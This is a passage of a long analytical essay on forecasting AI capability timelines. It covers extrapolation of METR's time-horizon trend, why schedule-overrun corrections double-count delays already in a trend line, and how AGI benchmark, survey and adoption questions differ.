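A working month of 167 hours, one twelfth of a 2,000-hour year, is a useful threshold for comparing forecasts. Starting from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the number of doublings is

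log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8.

At 131 days per doubling, that takes 498 days, or about 16 months, which gives June 2027. At seven months per doubling it takes about 27 months, which gives May 2028. (The unrounded 196 days would give about 25 months.)

The choice between the two rates thus moves the date by most of a year. The starting level is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives the 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. At the faster rate, the wait is 21 months if the starting level is 5.3 hours and 6 months if it is 66 hours.

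Requiring 80 percent reliability makes a larger difference. METR finds that 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at very similar rates, so the same formula applies, but with a starting horizon of 70 minutes. Reaching 167 hours takes 7.2 doublings, or about 31 months at the faster rate. With the same model, tasks and trend, the forecast would therefore be late 2028.

Extending a trend by 16 months from about three years of data is a short extrapolation by the standards of the hindcasts. The analyst's hypothetical forecast for June 2029 reaches almost as far ahead as the post-2023 data reach back. If AI progress behaves like the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, uncertainty about the rate contributes nearly as much error at that distance as future shocks do.

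### Too few long tasks

METR acknowledges that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that no task was longer than 30 hours. A working month is more than five times that, so the forecast extends to task lengths at which nobody had tested the measure.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the top of the range of task lengths. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and raises the 50 percent horizon. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change raised its success rate.

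Here are METR's estimates of the main uncertainties, as of March 2026, with their effect on a date at 131 days per doubling:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 either way | About 4 months either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up to 3 months later |
| Using only private tasks | Down by 40% for Opus 4.6 | About 3 months later |
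| Errors in human task times | Down by perhaps 30%, possibly 0 to 60% | About 2 months later, possibly 0 to 6 |

The private-task figure is lower because Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few public tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the gap mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Most of the plausible changes shorten recent horizons, but the resulting horizons generally stay within METR's published ranges.

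METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human task times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same proportion moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But an error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

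### Measurements since February 2026

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the result as at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, and lists only 5 of the 228 tasks as taking a human at least 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the update added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, it reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

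These figures allow a rough check on the February calculation. OpenAI released Astra about seven months after Opus 4.6 came out. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would have grown to about 36 hours by then at the faster rate, or about 25 at the slower rate. If "about a week" means a 40-hour working week, the result is slightly above the faster projection. The comparison is loose, because METR changed the tasks in between and "about a week" is a round number.

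If the extrapolation starts again from 40 hours in September 2026, a working month is 2.1 doublings away. At 4.3 months per doubling, a model would reach it around the beginning of June 2027, almost the same date as before. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach it in April.

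## Why does a correction for late projects not carry over to a trend line?

The June 2027 date for a model that can do a working month's work includes no extra time for delays. In November 2023, three forecasters argued about whether to add extra time to AGI dates in the written debate *AI Timelines*. They were Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who then worked at OpenAI, the funder Open Philanthropy and the research organization Epoch, respectively.

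### Four, 13 and 40 years

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI systems would be able to replace 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. A job counted once AI could do it, even if employers still hired people.

Cotra thought Kokotajlo's story made sense, but she gave it about a 25 percent chance, while he gave it 50. She complained that his timetable left "little room for Hofstadter's law", the joke that everything takes longer than you expect. Erdil made the same complaint about Cotra's timetable.

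Kokotajlo guessed that he, Erdil and Cotra disagreed about the form of the correction. He thought of it as adding about three years, while the other two seemed to multiply the length of the forecast. Erdil confirmed that he multiplied, and said he would do so when lengthening a forecast about anything. Adding a fixed number of years seemed "pretty bad" to him unless something about the field called for it. Cotra didn't say which she preferred.

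Kokotajlo replied that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, and that it applies to forecasts people make by imagining a series of steps. He didn't think it applied to extrapolated trends. He argued that nobody looks at a graph of Moore's law or solar power and halves the slope because things take longer than expected.

He did apply the law to part of his own forecast. He could easily imagine AGI arriving in 2025, but he got that date by imagining the steps leading to it, so he doubled the wait from two years to four, which gave 2027. His later scenarios looked more like extrapolated trends, so he did not adjust them. He was open to moving his median back a few more years, but found it very implausible that he should add 15.

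Later in the debate, Kokotajlo wrote a step-by-step scenario. A company releases a larger model in early 2024 and trains it to act as an agent later that year. It does the same with a bigger model in 2025. By early 2026 AI is doing nearly all of the company's research, and superintelligence follows by the autumn. Cotra said most of her uncertainty was about whether each stage would take more computing power or more tedious engineering than he had allowed. A reviewer of any project schedule would have the same worry. Kokotajlo afterward explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and that his median was about a year later than the scenario.

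### Adding years or multiplying them

Adding a fixed amount makes sense if the delay happens once, as when a project starts late, while multiplying makes sense if every stage takes longer than planned. The two methods give similar results for short forecasts but very different ones for long forecasts. Adding three years to the three medians of 4, 13 and 40 years gives 7, 16 and 43 years, while multiplying them by 1.5 gives 6, 19.5 and 60.

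Kokotajlo said that in a sense he was multiplying too, but only in the scenarios where AGI comes soon. An invented example shows why this can look like adding. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive through a plan that takes two years or a trend that takes seven, for an average wait of 4.5 years. Doubling only the plan raises the average to 5.5 years, while doubling both raises it to 9. Two forecasters could therefore agree that plans take twice as long as expected and still differ by 3.5 years, because only one of them also doubles the trend.

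In the comments under the debate, Kokotajlo said that doubling or tripling a plan's length was reasonable, but multiplying it by ten was not. If a plan needed that much correction, he would discard it and use the graphs instead. So for him the trend limits how far a correction can push the date.

One commenter agreed that Hofstadter's law doesn't apply to curves, but thought Kokotajlo hadn't corrected his short scenarios enough. The commenter expected AI companies to need new techniques, because they had plenty of text to train on but very few examples of the reasoning behind tasks that take days or weeks. The commenter doubted that four years was long enough to find, refine and scale up those techniques. This objection concerns the steps in the scenarios, so Kokotajlo could accept it without changing his mind about trends.

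### Counting the same delays twice

Kokotajlo supported his claim with an analogy. The reasoning behind it can be laid out in five steps:

1. Planners leave out delays that projects like theirs usually suffer, so their plans are too short by some typical factor.
2. A schedule correction multiplies the planned time by that factor, which puts the missing delays back.
3. The measurements behind a capability trend come from models that companies finished and released, after whatever delays they ran into.
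4. The slope of the trend therefore already includes a typical amount of delay.
5. Multiplying a wait calculated from that slope by the same factor counts the delays twice.

Suppose an AI company always plans to release a new model in 8 months and always takes 12. Each new model doubles the time horizon three times. Someone who believed the company's plans would expect a doubling every 2.7 months, but each doubling actually takes 4. Multiplying the expected doubling time by 1.5 corrects the error.

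An analyst who has never seen the plans counts three doublings in 12 months from the release dates and also gets 4 months per doubling. If she multiplies this by 1.5 because projects run late, she gets 6 months per doubling. The next model would then take 18 months, which is 2.25 times the company's plan, although its models have always taken 1.5 times as long as planned.

A constant delay shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If every model came out exactly six months later than planned, the line would sit six months further to the right. The analyst still wouldn't need to correct for the delay, because she starts from the latest measured level, which the delay has already lowered.

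The argument assumes that future delays will be about as bad as past ones, but it gives no reason to expect the trend to continue. Fithian and his coauthor Drew Nguyen point out that METR's statistical model uses the difficulty of tasks and the success of AI systems, but not release dates. The exponential growth appears when someone plots the results against time. Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute the growth, but nothing in the method requires it to continue.

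### Doubling the 16 months

Kokotajlo's remark about halving the slope is easy to test on the working-month forecast. That forecast started from 12 hours in February 2026 and needed 3.8 doublings, which take about 16 months at 4.3 months each. Suppose a reviewer doubles the wait to allow for Hofstadter's law. The new date is October 2028, and each doubling now has to take

2 × 4.3 = 8.6 months.

That is slower than both of METR's trends, the recent one and the seven-month one it found over the whole period since 2019. The seven-month trend gives a wait of 27 months, and the reviewer's date is about five months later than that.

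The reviewer's doubling time of 8.6 months, or about 262 days, is also far outside the statistical error of the recent trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software market, refitted METR's data for models since 2023 and found a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 102 to 154 days. That interval implies a wait of about 13 to 19 months for tasks a working month long. The interval understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for little of the doubt about whether METR chose representative tasks and none of the doubt about whether the trend will last.

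With a doubling time of 8.6 months, the time horizon would have grown from 12 hours to only about 21 hours by September 2026. Both uncorrected trends give a higher figure, and the reported horizon was much longer, at a working week, so even this loose comparison doesn't support slowing the trend down.

The reviewer could still be right about October 2028, but only if AI progress slows below its average pace since 2019, and records of late projects are not evidence that it will.

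### Unknown factors work in both directions

Other people add time because they suspect that something they haven't thought of will get in the way. A commenter on the 2023 debate admitted to adding "fudge factors" of this kind.

Kokotajlo answered that unknown factors are separate from the planning fallacy. Progress may run into obstacles that nobody has thought of, but it may also speed up for unexpected reasons. Unknown factors should therefore widen a forecast by adding probability to both early and late dates. He thought many people add it only to late dates, and called this a huge mistake.

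The commenter had worked on civil engineering projects and consumer products, where surprises were mostly bad, and wondered why surprises in Moore's law and solar panels seemed more evenly balanced, or even mostly good. Kokotajlo thought the difference came from the method of forecasting. Most surprises in building a bridge are bad because the plan assumes little will go wrong, but someone extending a trend starts from a record that already includes ordinary bad luck, so surprises can go either way.

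Tests of trend forecasts against past data give him some support. Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias in such forecasts up to 11 years ahead, although they had left out technologies whose costs didn't fall.

The wait is the number of doublings needed divided by the number of doublings per year, so a slowdown in the yearly rate adds more time than an equal speedup removes. Late dates therefore end up further from the middle of the forecast than early ones, even when surprises are balanced.

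A doubling time of 4.3 months is about 2.8 doublings per year. Here is what happens to the working-month forecast if the true rate is higher or lower by 1.4 doublings per year:

| Doublings per year | Doubling time | Wait | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 2.9 months | 10.9 months | 5.4 months earlier |
| 2.8 | 4.3 months | 16.3 months | none |
| 1.4 | 8.6 months | 32.6 months | 16.3 months later |

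If progress is slower than forecast, the date moves three times as far as it would if progress were faster by the same amount. If the three rates are equally likely, the average wait is about 20 months, but the median is still 16.3. If there is any chance that progress stops, the average wait is infinite, while the median may barely change.

The bottom row shows the reviewer's date, October 2028. This is her central estimate, so she thinks the doubling time is as likely to be longer than 8.6 months as shorter. A forecaster with wide uncertainty might well consider October 2028 possible without making it their central estimate.

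The effect is small when the range of rates is narrow. Over the interval of 102 to 154 days per doubling, the early and late forecast dates are each a little over three months from the middle one. Most of the long tail comes from wider doubts, such as whether the trend will last.

Published AGI forecasts have this lopsided shape. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all had the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord's own forecast for AI that transforms the world has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away, so the early end is 9 years before the median and the late end is 88 years after it.

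It is easy to mistake a wide forecast for a corrected one. In Kokotajlo's latest forecast, for example, the most likely year is 2028 but the median is 2030. Someone who cites the most likely year will usually give an earlier date than someone who cites the median of the same forecast. A listener could mistake the two-year difference for a delay that one of them had added.

### When a date is too close for good surprises

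Cotra made a stronger argument for later dates in the 2023 debate. She said that when the choice is between "within four years" and "more than four years", almost any doubt favors the longer period. Doubt about how quickly AI will become robust against strange or hostile inputs, for instance, can hardly bring a four-year date much closer, but it can easily push it back by decades.

She also said she was less worried about 20-year forecasts because there are many more examples of big, difficult society-wide changes happening in 20 years than in 4.

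If AGI is forecast to arrive in four years, it can come at most four years early, but it can be late by any amount, so the average date should be later than the forecast. But the median need not change. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to go twice as fast as expected or half as fast. AGI then takes either two years or eight, with half the probability still on each side of four.

Her argument is a better reason to be less confident than to expect AGI later. Someone who is 90 percent sure of AGI within four years should become less sure after thinking of ten things they don't understand. But the same doubts could also make someone who expects AGI late less confident. Erdil gave AGI by 2027 a 6 percent chance, and he could reasonably have raised that figure after learning that he understood the problem less well than he thought.

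Doubt can move the median if the forecaster responds by giving weight to another method with later dates. Erdil, for example, gave a 50 percent chance that the kind of model Cotra and Kokotajlo used, which estimates how much computing power AGI needs and when companies will have it, captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of it, his date for remote jobs would have been about the same as Cotra's. But if it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI, and thought that without one it could take a very long time. He therefore gave a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175.

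Doubt about a trend can change a short forecast a lot. Suppose a trend implies a 50 percent chance of AGI within four years, but a forecaster gives the trend only half weight. If her fallback view gives almost no chance of AGI in that time, her overall chance falls to about 25 percent and her median moves past four years. This is a good reason to forecast a later date, and it is unrelated to planners' optimism. The size of the change depends on how much she trusts the trend and what she believes if it fails, so she should be ready to defend both.

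### Choosing which curve to extend

The slope of a trend line may already reflect past delays, but a forecaster still has to choose which slope to use. *The Customer Is the Builder* uses METR's recent pace, while *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) bases its projections on the older seven-month figure.

Changing only the year a trend starts can more than double the projected wait until AI can do tasks that take a person a working month. The wait is 11 months if the trend starts in 2024, 16 months if it starts in 2023, and about 25 months if it starts in 2019.

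A forecaster can also choose a different quantity to extend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimated doubling times for several quantities, using data from 2010 to 2024. The computing power used to train leading models doubled every 5.3 months, while the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, doubled every 8.9 months. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it would take about 53 months for computing power and 89 months for parameters. The 95 percent interval for computing power is only 5.1 to 5.5 months, but it doesn't show whether computing power was the right quantity to extend.

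The shape of the curve is also in question. METR reported that an exponential explains 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons among 15 leading models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reanalyzes the same models and proposes a competing hypothesis. A close fit to past data is weaker evidence of continued exponential growth than it looks, because a curve that eventually levels off can be almost identical to an exponential in its early part. Time horizons have kept growing quickly since METR published those results, so any leveling off had not appeared by the autumn of 2026.

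The essay *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* approves of METR's work but accuses people of returning to its plot because of the answer it gives. It argues that most other outside views give later dates for AGI.

If that is true, even a trend line fitted in good faith will tend to give dates that are too early. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Someone who compares several uncertain curves and keeps the fastest has probably picked one that overstates the pace by chance.

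This can justify a later date, and the curves give an estimate of how much later. The three starting years give an average wait of about 17 months, so a forecaster who picked 11 months because it sounded exciting should add about six, while one who picked 25 because it sounded sober should subtract eight. Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by choosing the quantity and the starting year before calculating the resulting date.

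### Obstacles unlike the earlier ones

A trend line's slope reflects the kinds of delay that have happened before, but not the effect of an obstacle that the field hasn't reached yet. The aircraft speed record, for example, rose for decades despite the usual troubles of aircraft development, then stopped. A forecast that extended the trend past that point would have been wrong even if it had doubled the predicted wait.

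The podcast episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* covers 14 mistakes that Ord often sees in thinking about AGI dates. The first is assuming that AI research is just hill-climbing, which means making one small improvement after another. If AGI needs an idea that small improvements can't reach, the trend could look steady until it stalls.

In 2023 Cotra and Erdil had particular obstacles in mind. Cotra thought language models were still much worse than people at learning unfamiliar things from a few examples. She expected companies to get around this, but thought they would need larger models or more tedious engineering than Kokotajlo allowed for. Erdil expected some weaknesses to last much longer. He thought that in ten years AI systems might still lose track of long chains of reasoning or have poor intuitions about which research to pursue.

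They also worried about money and chips. AI companies had started by spending very little on training compared with what they could afford, so they could scale up quickly by spending more. Cotra expected single training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, she thought, growth would slow because companies would need more data centers, chip factories and equipment for them.

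This worry can be turned into a forecast. Suppose that time horizons double twice more at the recent pace and then half as fast, because spending can no longer grow as quickly. The wait for a working month becomes

2 × 4.3 + 1.8 × 8.6 ≈ 24 months,

which is about eight months longer than before. A critic could check both assumptions against data on spending and chip production.

The trend's slope may also leave out new sources of speed. Kokotajlo guessed that OpenAI's research could go about ten times faster if it had AI engineers that worked like remote employees but thought ten times as fast. Cotra agreed that AI would speed up research, but thought ten times was a lot and expected a period in which people had to rearrange their work around the new systems. A forecaster who slows the trend to account for new obstacles should also explain why they expect those obstacles to outweigh the help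 from AI.

By early 2025, AI had progressed faster than forecasters expected in some ways and slower in others. Cotra had expected AI systems to take 2 to 3 years to reach the top scores on a set of agent benchmarks she had funded. It now looked like they would take 1 to 1.5 years, and she moved her AGI dates substantially earlier. Erdil had also seen faster progress than he expected in several areas, and moved his median for when remote jobs would be automated from 40 years away to 30. But he thought that long-term coherence and the ability to act independently were improving at about the rate he had predicted, so he kept most of his caution. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. He said that performance on the important benchmarks had improved faster than he expected, but major new models had come out more slowly.

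If a forecaster can name a new kind of obstacle and say roughly when it will start to matter, that is a good reason to forecast a later date. A general feeling that such an obstacle must exist is better expressed as a wider range of dates.

### Steps hidden in the threshold

Even if the trend continues as expected, crossing a benchmark threshold may not bring about the event people care about. *The Customer Is the Builder* projects when time horizons will reach a working day, week, month and year, but warns that these dates are not forecasts of AI replacing commercial software. A company that wants to build its own replacement also has to think about security, maintenance and how the new program will work with its other systems.

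Cotra underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks but expected a useful product too early. AI progressed faster than she predicted on the benchmarks she had funded. She had also expected that by the start of 2025 an AI agent would be booking her flights and restaurants and doing simple shopping, but no such product worked well enough for her to use. This is one person's experience, and she thought programmers were getting far more out of AI than she was.

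Kokotajlo thought such gaps arose because AI products took a lot of tedious work and time to find customers, even when the underlying models were good enough. He expected AI companies to use automated engineers on their own research well before the rest of the economy used them, and Cotra agreed.

When he used METR's trend himself, he allowed more time than it implied. In 2025 he noted that time horizons had reached 40 minutes and were doubling about every 200 days. At that rate they would pass eight hours in about two years, but he guessed that AI would need about four years to match a professional at a day's research or coding. He didn't explain the difference, but he remarked that succeeding at half of the tasks that take a person a day seemed worse than doing them as well as the person.

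If a forecaster has treated a benchmark score as if it were a working product, her date is too early because it is the date of the score. She can fix that by adding time for the remaining work, with or without an allowance for lateness. If she expects the trend to reach her threshold in 16 months, and expects to need another 6 to turn the model into something an employer can rely on, her corrected date is 22 months away.

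Those six months are a plan. If similar product launches have taken 1.5 times as long as planned, she should allow nine months for the launch, for a total of 25 months. Multiplying the full 22 months by 1.5 would give 33, and the extra eight months would come from correcting a trend for delays it already includes.

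## Which AGI questions are schedules, which are trends and which are neither?

The forecaster who allowed 16 months for a trend and 6 for a product launch knew which months to stretch, because she had kept the two apart. Published AGI forecasts rarely come divided up like that. Someone who reads "AGI by 2030" has to work out what kind of date it is before deciding whether to move it. Five questions help:

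1. Did the forecaster build the date from steps or from a measured series? Only a list of steps has a planned duration to stretch.
2. Must one named team deliver? If any team will do, one company's delay may not matter.
3. Do the data already contain past delays? If they do, adding the usual overrun counts it twice.
4. Are there finished comparables? Without them, nobody can say how large a correction should be.
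5. Can someone cut the scope to meet the date? If so, finishing on time may only mean that the product got smaller.

A date built from steps for a named team, with no past delays in it, is a schedule. A date read off a measured series that any team can extend is a trend. Many AGI questions are neither, or are a mixture:

| Question | Steps or series? | One named team? | Past delays in the data? | Finished comparables? | Can the scope shrink? | Kind |
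|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's roadmap goal | Steps | Yes | No | For parts of the plan | Yes | Schedule |
| A model release | Usually steps | Yes | Only if dated from earlier releases | Yes | Yes | Usually a schedule |
| A benchmark threshold | Series | No | Yes | Past technology trends | No, if the test stays fixed | Trend |
| Several abilities in one system | Mixed | No | For some abilities | Few | Slightly, through the judges | Neither |
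| Automation of a job | Usually judgment | No | Only in data on use | Earlier technologies | The job itself changes | Neither |
| Share of work done by AI | Series, if someone measures it | Sometimes | Yes | Earlier technologies | The work itself changes | Adoption trend |

The invented team's project to build an automated researcher meets every criterion for a schedule. A reviewer can find similar past projects for the computing cluster and the training run, but not for the finished researcher. The company could also meet its date by giving the name "automated researcher" to a system that still needs a lot of supervision.

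Whether a model release is a schedule question or a trend question depends on how the forecaster got the date. If the company has announced a June release, the forecaster should adjust for how late its earlier models were. If she used the usual gap between the company's releases, the date needs no such adjustment.

Benchmark thresholds are the clearest examples of trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about the future of AI. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster chose 2028, and the median member of the public chose 2037.

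When the survey opened in April 2026, the best 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. That would take about 10 months at the recent pace METR measured and 16 at the older one, both of which give a date in 2027. Horizons would reach eight hours in 2030 only if they doubled every 18 to 23 months. The record of late projects is not a good reason to expect such a slowdown, though an expert might have good reasons to expect one.

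### Several abilities in one system

One of the most cited AGI forecasts comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In early December 2026 its forecasters' estimate was April 15, 2030. The full wording, which Manifold copied for its own prediction market, requires a "single unified software system" that can do four things:

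- pass a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test", in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to unmask it as a machine;
- put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robot hardware;
- score at least 75 percent on every subject, and 90 percent on average, in a large set of exam-style questions;
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

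The system must also be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report on its progress with the car.

A question like this can't resolve until the last condition is met. If the four conditions were met in 2025, 2026, 2027 and 2031, the answer would be 2031, and solving the programming problems a year sooner would make no difference. The written tests look much closer to solved than the model car task, so the date probably depends on robots, and a trend in coding ability is the wrong one to extend when forecasting it.

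The arithmetic gets worse when the dates are uncertain. Suppose each of the four conditions has a 50 percent chance of being met by 2030. If the same advance would bring all four, the chance of getting them all by then is still 50 percent. If they are independent, it is

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 percent. For even odds on all four, each would need a chance of about 84 percent, because 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5. AI abilities tend to improve together, so the truth is somewhere in between, but the median for the whole question should normally be later than the median for its hardest part.

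This is the same arithmetic that makes plans run late when any of ten things can go wrong. It is a reason to forecast a later date even without a project schedule. But the forecaster should calculate the size of the adjustment from the conditions themselves, since the average overrun on railways is irrelevant here.

Metaculus has an easier question, about "weakly general" AI, which shows how long one last condition can delay a question's resolution. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a count by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. In his count, GPT-3 (released in 2020) met the condition on resolving ambiguous pronouns, GPT-4 (2023) met the one on a college entrance exam, and GPT-4.5 (2025) passed a weak Turing test, so by February 2026 only the condition on an old Atari video game remained.

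The game is *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the system has to learn it in less than 100 hours of play. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on a personal website, whybyfire argues that the question seems to have been "resolved in spirit" since 2020. That may be right, but a forecaster has to predict the official result. The delay may be partly because few companies care about this game, and a forecaster can't use a capability trend or a table of overruns to predict when somebody will choose to run a test.

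A question's resolution rules can also bring its date forward. The harder Metaculus question can resolve without a demonstration of the system, because Metaculus accepts either a credible statement by the developers that their system meets all four conditions or a majority vote of a three-person committee.

Some forecasts state no conditions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary, examines the predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*. When a prediction has several conditions, Benaich grades it on all of them, including the hardest. His last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so Lee concludes that nobody will be able to grade it. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether it is about a schedule, a trend or neither.

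### What the surveys asked

LEAP's own AGI question requires a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. The date therefore depends on the last occupation in which a system meets this standard. The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so their forecasts also include the time it takes to persuade people.

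The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median date of 2047. People often quote such dates without the "if". Combining the experts' two medians gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050. Their conditional forecast reaches 75 percent in 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. These combined figures are rough because the medians may come from different people.

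The widest gap between two AGI dates comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Some of the 2,778 respondents were asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their answers produced a date of 2047. Others were asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and their answers produced a date of 2116.

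An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet respondents gave a later date for occupations than for tasks. Sarma and colleagues count deployment as part of the later date, but both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Deployment can therefore explain the gap only if many respondents ignored that instruction. Grace and colleagues consider this possible but say they don't know the cause.

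The two questions had different lead-ups. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think about the slowest case, while people asked about "every task" may have pictured a typical one. If so, the "every task" date is earlier partly because respondents forgot that it depends on the slowest task.

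The forecasts even depended on the format of the answer. Respondents who gave the year by which machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while answers from those who gave the chance of arrival by a fixed year implied 34 years. Neither number comes with a plan or an extrapolated measurement, so it makes little sense to multiply either by a typical project overrun.

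### How fast people start using AI

An adoption milestone, such as AI handling half of all customer service calls, is defined by how widely people use AI. It can come long after AI is able to do the work, which is why Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability, deployment and the transformation of society.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debated how long the delay might be. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. For example, a travel-booking agent has to encounter unusual cases before it can learn to handle them, and it will encounter many of them only while doing real work for organizations. Collecting that experience takes time, and customers may not want to be the ones who find the mistakes.

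Cotra asked what would happen if AI could learn the necessary skills from games, code and simulations, where practice is easy. Narayanan agreed that this would count strongly against a speed limit. He also thought that tools that write research reports were already more useful than tools that shop for their users because a report-writing tool can make a mistake without doing much harm, while a shopping tool spends real money.

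Cotra suggested an experiment in which a small team tries to build an agent that shops or plans a wedding reliably, even if it is far too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said that success would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. So they disagree partly about capability, and the experiment could settle that part without waiting for adoption.

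They also had different events in mind. Cotra accepted that AI could take a long time to replace the last job, because that depends on the most cautious users, in fields such as medicine and law. She worried more about the first drastic consequences, which need only one user. AI companies might apply their systems almost entirely to their own research, so people outside would see little change until very late. Narayanan expected the effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happened inside the companies, but said that evidence of companies giving AI wide authority over their internal decisions would substantially change his views.

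Some people argue that AGI wouldn't spread like earlier technologies, because a system that could do an entire job could step into it like a new employee. This seems plausible for remote work in companies that are free to hire whom they like, but it is less persuasive where the law requires a licensed human or the job needs machines that somebody has to build.

Economists, at least, expect the use of AI to change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives their forecasts for what appears to be the share of American adults who are working or looking for work. That share was 62.6 percent in 2025, and the median economist expects it to be 55 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The economists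 could be badly wrong, but their forecast shows that someone can assume fast progress in AI and still expect most adults to be working or looking for work in 2050.

The target of an automation forecast also changes over time. Narayanan describes jobs as bundles of tasks. When AI takes over some of the tasks, employers redefine the job around the rest. A forecast that AI will automate "programming" by some date could therefore fail even if AI can do everything that programmers did when the forecaster made it. The goal keeps getting harder, unlike in a project where the team can reduce the scope to meet a deadline.

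Cotra gave a similar example for the share of work done by AI. One proposed milestone is the percentage of current software issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can solve one type of issue, people will give it every issue of that type, leaving the ones it can't solve. The share still measures something useful, but the same level of ability can produce different shares.

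A share can't be extended like a time horizon either, because it stops at 100 percent. Lee reports internal Anthropic figures showing that the company's AI, Claude, led under 1 percent of its model research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Going from 1 to 26 percent takes 4.7 doublings, or one every five and a half weeks. Extending that rate would have Claude leading all of the work by November.

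Adoption more often follows an S-shaped curve, in which the odds, meaning the share done by AI divided by the share done by people, grow at a steady rate. At 1 percent the odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.01, and at 26 percent they are about 0.35, a 35-fold increase in six months. At 90 percent they are 9, another 26-fold increase, which at the same rate takes

6 × ln(26) ÷ ln(35) ≈ 5.5 months,

or until early 2027. Reaching 99 percent takes about four months more. Two measurements from one company can't show whether the curve really has this shape, and the last few percent may be the hardest.

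### Three dates for self-driving cars

People have made all three kinds of forecast about self-driving cars. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. That was a company promise, with a named team and a deadline about 20 months away. Tesla started carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee in each car. Delivering this tiny part of the original goal took 74 months, 3.7 times as long as promised. On the curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to late computing projects, only about 6 percent overran by that much. An ordinary schedule correction would therefore have given a later date, but one still far too early.

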